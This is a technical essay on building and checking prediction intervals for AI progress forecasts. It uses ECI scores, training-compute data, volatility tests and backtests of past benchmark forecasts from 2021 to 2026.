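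The problem is harder to see with a random walk that keeps the old drift, because its intervals can have good coverage at short horizons even when the slope is badly wrong. The random walk restarts from the latest score, so each one-step forecast is only 3.6 points too low, and the interval is wide enough to cover that error from the second forecast onward. Two years ahead, the error is four times as large, at 14.2 points, but the interval is only twice as wide if the forecaster ignores uncertainty in the drift. Even after the one-step interval has fully adapted, to ±5.9 points, the two-year interval is ±11.7 points, which is too narrow to cover the error.

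The signs of the errors help separate the two problems, because higher volatility produces large errors in both directions, while a missed acceleration produces errors mostly in one. In the half-yearly ECI series, all four one-step forecasts from the trend line were too low. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, all four would have the same sign 1 time in 8. Six in a row would be more convincing, since the chance is 1 in 32, but collecting six half-yearly errors takes three years. Meanwhile, the forecaster can adjust the two ends of the interval separately, so that misses above the interval raise only the upper end.

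### Allowing for a wrong curve

One remedy is to average over several curves. The forecaster gives each curve k a weight w_k and mixes the forecast distributions. If a curve's forecast has mean m_k and standard deviation s_k, and m̄ is the weighted average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

Σ w_k (s_k² + (m_k − m̄)²).

The first term is the uncertainty within each curve, and the second is the disagreement between the curves. For the 125-year date, the standard deviation is roughly 7 months for the linear curve and 11 for the quadratic. With equal weights, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 18 months, and about three quarters of its variance comes from the disagreement, which an interval from either curve alone omits.

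The weights are hard to justify when the curves fit equally well. Stacking chooses the weights that best predict left-out results. When Korenblit compared a straight line with a line that bends in early 2024, stacking gave the bent line 64% of the weight. But he found that the two fitted almost equally well, and he called the result "a lean, not a clear win". Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the quadratic and the power law both accelerate, so including both gives acceleration twice the weight of a single curve.

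The choice of curves can determine whether the interval has an upper end. If the saturating curve gets a weight of 25%, the mixture has roughly a 25% chance that the time horizon never reaches 125 years, so no finite 95% interval for the date exists. The average date can also be misleading. For the linear and quadratic curves, the average is about April 2031, which is outside the linear curve's 95% interval and in the later part of the quadratic curve's.

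Another remedy is to let the slope drift. In the random walk, each gain then has its own expected size:

y_t = y_{t−1} + b_{t−1} + n_t, and b_t = b_{t−1} + u_t,

where b_t is the slope, the shocks n_t have standard deviation K as before, and the shocks u_t to the slope have standard deviation S. A change of slope affects every later step, so over τ steps it adds S²(τ − 1)τ(2τ − 1)/6 to the variance. For the half-yearly ECI series, with K at 4.75 points and S at 2, the interval becomes about 17% wider two years ahead and 53% wider four years ahead. This is a horizon-growing interval, because the extra width doesn't depend on recent errors. The centre does respond to them, and it moves towards a steeper slope when scores keep coming in above the forecast. But six changes can't provide a useful estimate of S. In short series, the estimate often comes out as zero even when the slope does drift,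 so the forecaster would have to choose a value by judgement. Gradual drift also suits slow changes better than abrupt ones.

A forecaster can account for abrupt changes with a prior on breaks, which gives the probability that one occurs and a distribution for its size. If we accept Epoch AI's break as the only one in its four years of data, the natural estimate is one every four years, which gives a 39% chance of at least one in the next two years. But a rate estimated from a single event is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval implies a chance anywhere between 1% and 94%.

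The prior matters for past breaks as well. Epoch AI's BIC values imply a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data should multiply the odds of a break by 5.7. A prior probability of 50% would rise to 85%, and one of 20% would rise to 59%. With more extreme curves, the data may hardly affect the answer. The Bayesian reanalysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the estimate of that date barely moved from the prior.

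Finally, forecasters can publish separate scenarios, each with its own interval, and explain what would make each one happen. They could start from METR's three doubling times. A slowdown scenario could use the argument in *METR Time Horizons* that the fast pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November report offers some support for continued fast progress, since it found no major obstacle to it at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

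Scenarios also need to specify what they measure. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Both trends could be correct, since METR's measures performance on benchmarks and Naam's measures real work.

Separate scenarios avoid a meaningless average and let readers apply their own weights. But without probabilities, a set of scenarios has no stated coverage, so nobody can score it, and a wide enough set will include almost any outcome. If the forecaster adds probabilities, the scenarios become a weighted average again, and the weights are just as hard to choose.

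## Whether AI series show changing volatility

Adaptive intervals help only if volatility changes over time and past errors reveal the change. There are standard tests for changing volatility, but the half-yearly ECI series has only six changes to test. The early changes have either about the same variance as the late ones or a hundred times as much, depending on which months the forecaster samples.

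### Two tests and their power

The variance-ratio test divides the changes into an early and a late group and compares their sample variances:

F = (larger variance)/(smaller variance).

If the changes are independent and normal and volatility is constant, the probability of a ratio of at least F has a simple form when each group has three changes:

p = 2/(1 + F).

The variance ratio must reach 39 for p to fall to 0.05, so one group's estimated volatility must be 6.2 times the other's. Even a large change in the true volatility rarely produces such a ratio.

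| True volatility in one group, relative to the other | Chance that p is below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Same | 5% |
| 2 times | 10% |
| 3 times | 19% |
| 6.2 times | 50% |
| 12.5 times | 80% |

For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, a forecaster needs roughly 37 changes, or more than 18 years of half-yearly data.

The p-value also relies heavily on the assumption that the changes are normally distributed, which can't be quite right for the ECI because a record never falls. A permutation test avoids this assumption by comparing the actual split with every other way of dividing the same changes. But six changes can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test's p-value can't fall below 0.1.

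Robert Engle's test for ARCH effects looks for clustering, where large errors follow large errors:

1. Subtract the average or the trend, and square the remaining errors.
2. Regress each squared error on the one before it (or on several earlier ones).
3. Multiply the R² of this regression by T, the number of pairs.

In a long series without clustering, TR² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Six changes form only five pairs, so TR² can't exceed 5, because R² can't exceed 1. The test can detect clustering only if R² is at least 0.77, and the 3.84 threshold is unreliable for such a short series.

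We can estimate how much data the test needs from the correlation between successive squared errors, which in a GARCH model is

a(1 − ab − b²)/(1 − 2ab − b²).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the values in the earlier example, the correlation is 0.32, and a large-sample approximation puts the number of forecast errors needed for an 80% chance of detecting changing volatility at about 75. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.85, typical of daily financial returns, the number rises to about 250. The real requirements are probably higher, because Hwang and Valls Pereira found that estimates from short series tend to understate how long turbulence lasts.

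### The ECI on different sampling dates

In the April/October series, the first three changes have a variance of 22.7 and the last three have a variance of 17.5. The ratio is 1.3 and p is 0.87, so the two halves look almost equally volatile.

Sampling at the end of each June and December gives 125.8, 125.8, 130.0, 142.7, 148.0, 154.7 and 162.5. The changes are 0, 4.2, 12.7, 5.3, 6.7 and 7.8 points. The first three changes have a variance of 41.9 and the last three a variance of 1.6, a ratio of 27 (p = 0.07). Sampled on these dates, progress seems erratic at first and much steadier since the end of 2024.

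That result depends partly on which edition of the index is used. The last value, 162.5, is Claude Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's September edition, while the others are from earlier editions. In the July edition, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. With 161.3 as the last value, the ratio rises to 69 and p falls to 0.03. If every value comes from the September edition, the ratio is 18 and p is 0.10. Late changes that are nearly equal have a tiny variance, so revising a single score by about one point can more than double the ratio.

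The September edition also lets readers compare all six pairs of months. Each series has seven scores, the earliest starting in March 2023 and the latest in August 2023.

| Sampled at the end of | Variance of first three changes | Variance of last three changes | Ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and September | 33.2 | 2.9 | 12 | 0.16 |
| April and October | 23.6 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| May and November | 15.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
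| June and December | 42.3 | 2.3 | 18 | 0.10 |
| July and January | 42.3 | 2.3 | 18 | 0.10 |
| August and February | 41.1 | 0.4 | 104 | 0.02 |

Choosing the most striking of several series makes a false alarm more likely, as does searching for a break date. For example, a forecaster could report only the August/February series and claim significant evidence of changing volatility. The six series also describe nearly the same progress, so they aren't six separate tests.

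The early changes vary more than the later ones in every row, which suggests that volatility may have fallen. However, some of the early variance comes from the change of slope in April 2024. If scores had followed Epoch AI's two trend lines exactly, the first three June/December changes would still have had a variance of about 3.

Engle's test gives no evidence of changing volatility on either the original April/October dates or the June/December dates. The test statistic, TR², is 0.9 for the April/October series and 0.6 for the June/December series. In both series, large squared errors tended to be followed by small ones, which is the opposite of clustering.

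The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 provide a slightly longer series. Their scores range from 2.2 points below Epoch AI's trend line to 1.7 points above it. The average squared deviation of the first six is 1.1 times that of the last six, and TR² is 1.9, again with a negative relationship. This is a rough check, because the records are unevenly spaced and the ratio would have to exceed about 5.8 to be significant. Still, the scatter shows no sign of having changed since reasoning models arrived.

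The sampling dates have a much larger effect on an adaptive interval than on a constant one. Using the September edition, a random walk forecast one step ahead has these 90% half-widths:

| Sampling dates | Volatility from all six changes | Volatility from the last three |
|---|---|---|
| April and October | ±10.8 | ±15.1 |
| June and December | ±9.3 | ±5.2 |

Moving the dates by two months alters the interval width by about 16% when the width is based on all six changes, but by a factor of almost three when it is based on only the last three. In the second case, the forecaster would be reacting to the choice of dates.

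### How steady progress can look volatile

Record-setting models are often released close together, so the choice of sampling date can determine which half-year several of them fall into. GPT-5 Pro held the record at 150.3 in October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro then raised it to 155.1 between 18 November and 11 December. An October sampling date falls just before this jump of almost five points, so the gain is 3.2 points in the half-year before that date and 11.4 in the half-year after. Sampling in June and December instead gives gains of 7.6 and 7.4.

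Even regular releases would produce some of this variation. If a new model came out every four months and each was 4.7 points better than the last, progress would average 14 points a year. Half-yearly gains would alternate between 4.7 and 9.3 points, because some half-years would contain one release and others two. The standard deviation of six such gains would be about 2.6 points, more than half of the ECI's 4.75.

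Series that keep only the best score also hide progress below the record. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, the record barely moved for a year. Yet in Epoch AI's September edition, the best score by any other developer rose from 114.7 in May 2023 (PaLM 2-L) to 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus), though the confidence intervals for these older models are wide. Competitors were catching up quickly, but only Claude 3 Opus set a new record, by 0.3 points. The Decoder describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch, so the flat stretch reflects GPT-4's lead as much as the pace of the field.

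The choice of scale can also make volatility appear to change. If a time horizon doubles every half-year from 1 hour to 64 hours, the changes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. The last three have 64 times the variance of the first three, and the test gives a p-value of 0.03 even though the series never departs from its trend. On a log scale, all six changes are equal.

Percentage scores have the opposite problem near the top of the range, because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. A model that gains one logit every half-year, starting from a score of 1.8%, would make these gains:

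| Half-year | Score at the end | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 7 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 8 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

Forecast errors follow the same pattern, so a GARCH model fitted to raw scores would estimate low volatility, then high, then low again, even if the errors were equally large throughout on the logit scale.

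Revised test sets and re-estimated scores add changes to a series that don't reflect AI progress. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an early Epoch AI table, 153.4 in the July edition and 153.1 in the September edition. A forecaster who takes each score from the edition current at the time mixes these revisions with real progress. It is best to recompute the whole series from one edition. For a backtest, though, the forecaster needs the old editions, because the revised scores weren't available on the forecast date.

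Measurement error also varies over the record and is easy to mistake for volatility. In the September edition, the 90% confidence interval is 9.3 points wide for GPT-4, 3.6 for GPT-5 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5.

### Growth in training compute

Training compute offers a much larger sample, because Epoch AI has estimates for hundreds of models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year, or doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates growth of 4.8 times per year for frontier models.

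In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. They also quote an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán for the largest training runs.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier models | 4.8 times | 4.1 to 5.6 |
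| Training compute, largest models, 2018 to 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Their hardware cost | 1.9 times | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Their power requirement | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 |

These are confidence intervals for growth rates, so a forecast of the next model also needs the scatter around the line. Epoch AI's fit for frontier models has an R² of 0.91. If the releases fell evenly over six years, they would typically deviate from the line by a factor of about 2.3. A 90% prediction interval would then extend about a factor of four in either direction, ignoring error in the estimated trend. A single R² summarizes the scatter over the whole period, so it can't show whether the scatter was larger in some years.

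A test comparing periods would have much more power with hundreds of models. If each half of the record had 200 models with independent errors, the variance-ratio test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in scatter as small as about 22%. But such a difference may come from the estimates.

When developers don't publish their training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's architecture and training data or from the hardware and training time. Its *Data on AI Models* labels each record "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). The next table treats these as 90% ranges and assumes that models' true compute scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 on a base-10 log scale.

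| Label | Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Scatter around the trend in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Speculative | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If developers become more secretive and the labels shift from "Confident" to "Speculative", the apparent scatter doubles. With a hundred models in each group, the variance-ratio test would strongly indicate a change in volatility, even though developers' decisions had become no less predictable. Weighted regression can correct for this if the labels are accurate.

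### Missing and misleading compute estimates

Forecasters often have no training compute estimates for the strongest closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's July table gives none for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does give estimates for two open-weight models from 2026, Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24. Grok 4, from July 2025, is estimated at 5 × 10^26. A forecaster who used only the available figures might conclude that the largest training runs had shrunk by a factor of about 50.

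Leaving out 2026 avoids that mistake but lengthens the forecast horizon. If the data end in August 2025, the horizon for a forecast of the end of 2027 is 2.4 years, compared with 1.4 years if another year of data were included. In a random walk with known drift, the missing year makes the interval about 31% wider. Filling the gaps with values from the trend line would make the interval too narrow, because the added points would have no scatter.

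Even the available estimates for closed models can differ widely. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, released four weeks after Grok 4, at 6.6 × 10^25 operations. The estimates for both models carry the "Speculative" label, so the range is about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 for GPT-5 and about 2 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28 for Grok 4. At fivefold annual growth, a forecast that starts from Grok 4 is more than seven times as high as one that starts from GPT-5.

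OpenAI reportedly used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released just over five months earlier. The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster defines the series. GPT-5 adds no new record to a series of the largest training runs to date, but it is a fall in a series of each company's newest flagship, where a volatility model would widen the next interval. Neither series shows the reason for the fall, which may be a temporary or lasting shift towards other ways of improving models.

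The link between compute and capability is also weaker in this case. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI, 12 points above GPT-4.5's 137.6, despite a reportedly smaller training run. An ECI forecast based on training compute needs to allow for such differences as well as for error in the compute forecast.

### Forecasts of hardware and training runs

Pilz and colleagues extrapolate their hardware trends to 2030. They start from xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, and assume that the leading system's chip count, hardware cost and power requirement keep growing at their past rates. This gives 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW in June 2030. They give no intervals and call the approach simplistic.

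The confidence intervals for the growth rates capture only part of the forecast uncertainty. Over five years, the interval for supercomputer performance implies 80- to 143-fold growth. The interval for power is wider, and applying it to Colossus's 300 MW gives about 3 to 15 GW. An interval for the leading system in 2030 would have to be wider still, because both Colossus and that system may lie above or below the trend.

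Incomplete data is another problem. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, and warn that adding a single system can significantly change its overall distribution. They found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 well above the later trend, but couldn't tell whether these were exceptional or whether they had missed comparable systems from the following years. Uneven coverage like this can make a series look volatile at first and calmer later. The cost figures are also uncertain. For 90% of systems, they expect the true hardware cost to be within about a factor of three of their estimate.

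Training compute can also depart from the hardware trend. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs required. A developer could therefore exceed the trend without waiting for new hardware, which is a reason to give a short-range compute forecast a long upper tail.

At longer horizons, the main risk may be that compute falls below the forecast. Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the compute available for a one-year run grows 3.2 times annually, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.3 to 4.3. The estimate rests on 19 models with figures for both compute and duration. If growth slowed from 4.8 to 3.2 times a year, the forecast for three years later would fall by a factor of 3.4.

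The growth rate of AI chip sales has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. In a volatility test of the whole series, that surge could easily look like a period of high volatility.

### Counting models above a threshold

Some forecasters predict how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute, often 10^25 or 10^26 operations. That count depends not only on the size of the largest training run but also on how developers divide their compute between large and small models.

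Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027. Its 80% intervals allow for uncertainty in hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute over models. Separate conservative and aggressive scenarios change the remaining assumptions to represent plausible extremes, and give about 10 and 80 models respectively. The interval within any one scenario does not account for this eightfold difference.

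Extrapolating current trends to the end of 2028 gives a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 operations, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. The upper end of both intervals is further from the median than the lower end because growth compounds. The intervals come from uncertainty about trends, so they don't depend on whether recent releases were unusually erratic.

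Errors in the estimates for individual models can also bias a count. If more models lie just below the threshold than just above it, random errors will move more models above it than below it. In the medians for 2028, the number of models roughly halves when the threshold rises tenfold. If this pattern held below 10^25, errors of the size allowed by the label "Likely" would raise the count by about 10%, and those allowed by "Speculative" would raise it by over 20%.

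### Many models, few frontier steps

The number of models is a poor guide to how much evidence there is about the frontier. Epoch AI's September edition of the ECI scores more than 200 models, but only 17 have set a record since GPT-4, and 12 of those came from OpenAI. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI added three points to the data set by releasing versions of GPT-5.6 that scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2, none of which set a record.

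Models from different companies also share hardware, training methods and competitive pressure. Between 2019 and 2021, for example, Nvidia's V100 accounted for more than 90% of installed performance in Pilz and colleagues' data. A delayed chip or an unusually effective new method therefore affects many models at once.

We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose a period contains n models whose deviations from a known trend are normal and have a correlation of ρ with each other. For estimating volatility, they are worth as much as

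n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

independent models. With 300 models and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 11. More models hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ², which is also about 11.

A forecaster could remove the shared part by measuring the scatter around each year's own average. That scatter would show how much models released in the same year differ from one another, but a forecast of the frontier has to allow for the shocks they have in common. The scatter could double because more companies had begun to train small models, even if the largest run remained just as predictable.

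The compute data support wider intervals for models with poor estimates and for longer forecast horizons. They provide no clear evidence that volatile years at the frontier tend to follow one another, so they don't justify an adaptive width. A direct test would use the largest training run in each year, but there are only 16 annual changes from 2010 to 2026. With eight in each half, the variance-ratio test would detect a doubling of volatility only about 40% of the time.

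## How past intervals for AI progress have performed

Since 2021, several groups have published forecasts of AI progress whose target dates have now passed. Few of these forecasts included an interval with a stated confidence level, and most of those intervals came from human judgement rather than a fitted trend. The forecasts still show where outcomes fell relative to expectations, and whether wider intervals would have been the right way to address the misses.

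### Forecasting contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains competition math problems, and MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects. The other two test video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the model. The 60 to 70 participants used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

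| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals were right and the outcomes independent, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. But both misses were on tests of language models, and a better language model usually does better on both tests, so the four outcomes were not all independent.

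The MATH result also depended on a single release. Results for a model called Minerva came out on the day the forecasts resolved and raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the forecasts had resolved a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of the forecasters had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide forecasters could make some distributions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said he hadn't reached the limit on MATH. On MMLU, he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the outcome if he could have chosen any width.

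In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he evaluated in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU record of 86.4% at his 66th, so even his central 50% intervals contained both. Forecasters on the site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters covered the MATH score but missed on MMLU for the second year in a row. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

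Two outcomes are too few to show that Steinhardt's intervals were well calibrated, since 50% intervals would contain both of two independent outcomes a quarter of the time. The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules. A further gain of about 10%, reported in the same paper as the record, didn't count because the method had used training data that the rules excluded.

A larger tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. The record passed that level by June 2023, a year early. Steinhardt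 attributes the low figure to their failure to predict Minerva, whose results appeared at about the time the first stage closed. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that scores on MATH, MMLU and a third benchmark, QuALITY, were well above expectations, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

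### A trend and a survey for the end of 2025

Studies that forecast benchmark scores from trends have mostly measured the size of the errors, rather than how often intervals contained the actual result. Pimpale and colleagues summarise Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a collection of many tasks, as finding that training compute predicted aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. An interval for a single task should therefore be wider than one for an average across tasks.

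Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all earlier groups. They scored only predictions for models that were the best so far. The method they later used for forecasting predicts a model's Elo rating (a score based on people's choices between pairs of answers) from its release date, and then its benchmark score from the rating. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a direct fit of scores to release dates.

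If such errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, a 90% interval would extend about 16 points either way. That interval would probably be too narrow for a forecast a year ahead, because some of the test periods lasted only two months.

In February 2025, the paper forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about the same three benchmarks and two others (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

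| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

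On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the trend and the survey missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, the survey did much better than the trend. However, the RE-Bench trend forecast was for simple agents, and the outcome was measured on only five of the seven tasks.

Measurement error can't explain the Cybench misses. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes on Planned Obsolescence that the winning model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 32 of 39 tasks. The binomial standard error on that score is about 6 percentage points, while the two forecasts were 16 and 20 points too low.

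Pimpale and colleagues gave intervals only for the dates on which scores would reach chosen levels. They expected RE-Bench to reach 1 in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The score was above 1 by the end of 2025, about a year ahead of the central date but probably inside the interval, which is easy to hit because it is almost eight years wide. The interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified, and from April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench. The scores at the end of 2025 are compatible with both. All three intervals came from refitting the curves to resampled data, which doesn't fully account for how much future models' scores will vary around the curves.

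Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the survey's 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome. This is much weaker evidence of good calibration than 684 independent outcomes would provide, for which the standard error would be only 1.5 points. There were only five outcomes, all involving the same generation of models, and a different result on Cybench alone could have turned dozens of misses into hits.

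There is also some uncertainty about the outcomes. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the 86% in the table may refer to the earlier figure. The FrontierMath respondents saw a starting score of about 24% from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, where the same model had scored at most 18.7%.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

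The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

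However, the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of them, which gives a standard error of 12 percentage points. The forecast was for the best score by any model, and when many models take a short test, the best score tends to overstate the ability of the model that achieved it. A forecaster should allow for this by raising the centre of the interval.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Three days before it closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the record kept doubling every 131 days, which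 is METR's estimate of the doubling time for 50% time horizons since 2023, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of December.

A result of 11 hours would show that the medians were too low, but not how well the panel's intervals performed. The institute published quantiles for some other questions, such as the arrival date of artificial general intelligence, but apparently not for this one. The spread of panellists' answers can't replace them, because it measures disagreement between people, not how uncertain each person was. For example, a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, but each of them could have been very uncertain or very sure.

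On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. This is a 60% interval for a date just under a year away. She also predicted an ECI of 169, without an interval.

A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. If her January distribution was roughly normal on a log scale, its 90% interval ran from about 9 to 63 hours, so her new central guess was well above it.

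Yet the February estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than the range she had forecast for December. METR's long-run trend would have given about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, also inside that interval. When measurements are this imprecise, noise may determine whether a forecast counts as correct. In a small poll, METR staff saw only about a 60% chance that METR would have an unambiguous figure for the end of 2026.

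### Narrow widths or low centres

The direction of the misses helps show whether the intervals' centres or widths were wrong. The early misses were mostly in the upper tail, which suggests that the centres were too low. Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise from 6.9% by 0.7 on the logit scale, but the scores rose by 2.6. An interval symmetric around their forecast on that scale would have had to run from 2% to 50% to contain the outcome, which would have been of little use to readers.

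The 2022 tournament gives clearer evidence that the intervals' centre mattered more than their width. In Steinhardt's comparison, the AI experts had higher medians than the superforecasters but narrower ranges from the median to the 95th percentile. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave the following chances that the 2024 scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated forecast, each should be 5%.

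| Benchmark | Above the experts' 95th percentile | Above the superforecasters' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 15% | 25% |
| MMLU | 30% | 50% |

The experts' ranges were still too narrow at the top. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH was almost the same as theirs (80.7% compared with 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%. That cut the chance of a result above it from 15% to 7%. He attributes his wider range to practice in calibration, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

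Forecasts for 2025 had no consistent bias. The survey medians were too low for two benchmarks, too high for one and nearly right for the other two. Cotra, who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, overestimated scores on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, the survey median was nearly perfect, but almost a quarter of the 80% intervals missed. Epoch AI puts the median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement at about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made after it at about 10% above.

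The survey's intervals performed worst on the combined revenue of three AI companies, where 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents had worked from a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date, since revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth implied by the median forecast to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest is because revenue grew faster than forecast.

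An interval whose width followed recent volatility would not have helped with the jump on MATH. The record had barely moved for ten months, so the interval would have been narrow just before the score rose by 43 points. The same thing happened on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within two months of the benchmark's publication. Earlier, scores on the language benchmark LAMBADA reportedly went from 7% to 49% within a year. Forecasters might do better with wider intervals for new benchmarks that few models have attempted. But people remember these three cases because the jumps were large, and a fair test would include new benchmarks on which scores stayed low.

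### How to backtest a short series

Forecasters don't have to wait for new outcomes if they can reconstruct what a method would have forecast in the past. A sound backtest goes through these steps:

1. Choose the target, the methods, the starting dates and the forecast horizons before looking at any results.
2. For each starting date, restore the data as they stood then. This excludes later models and later corrections to old scores.
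3. Refit everything, including the scale, the break date and any settings for the width.
4. Issue an interval for each forecast horizon, then move to the next starting date and repeat.
5. Score each forecast horizon separately by coverage, average width and interval score.

The second step is the hardest for AI series. Elo ratings, for example, are relative to the other models in the pool, so they can shift as new models join. A backtest that uses today's ratings gives the forecaster information from the future. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this problem for another of their measures, a summary of scores on several benchmarks, by recalculating it from the data available at each date.

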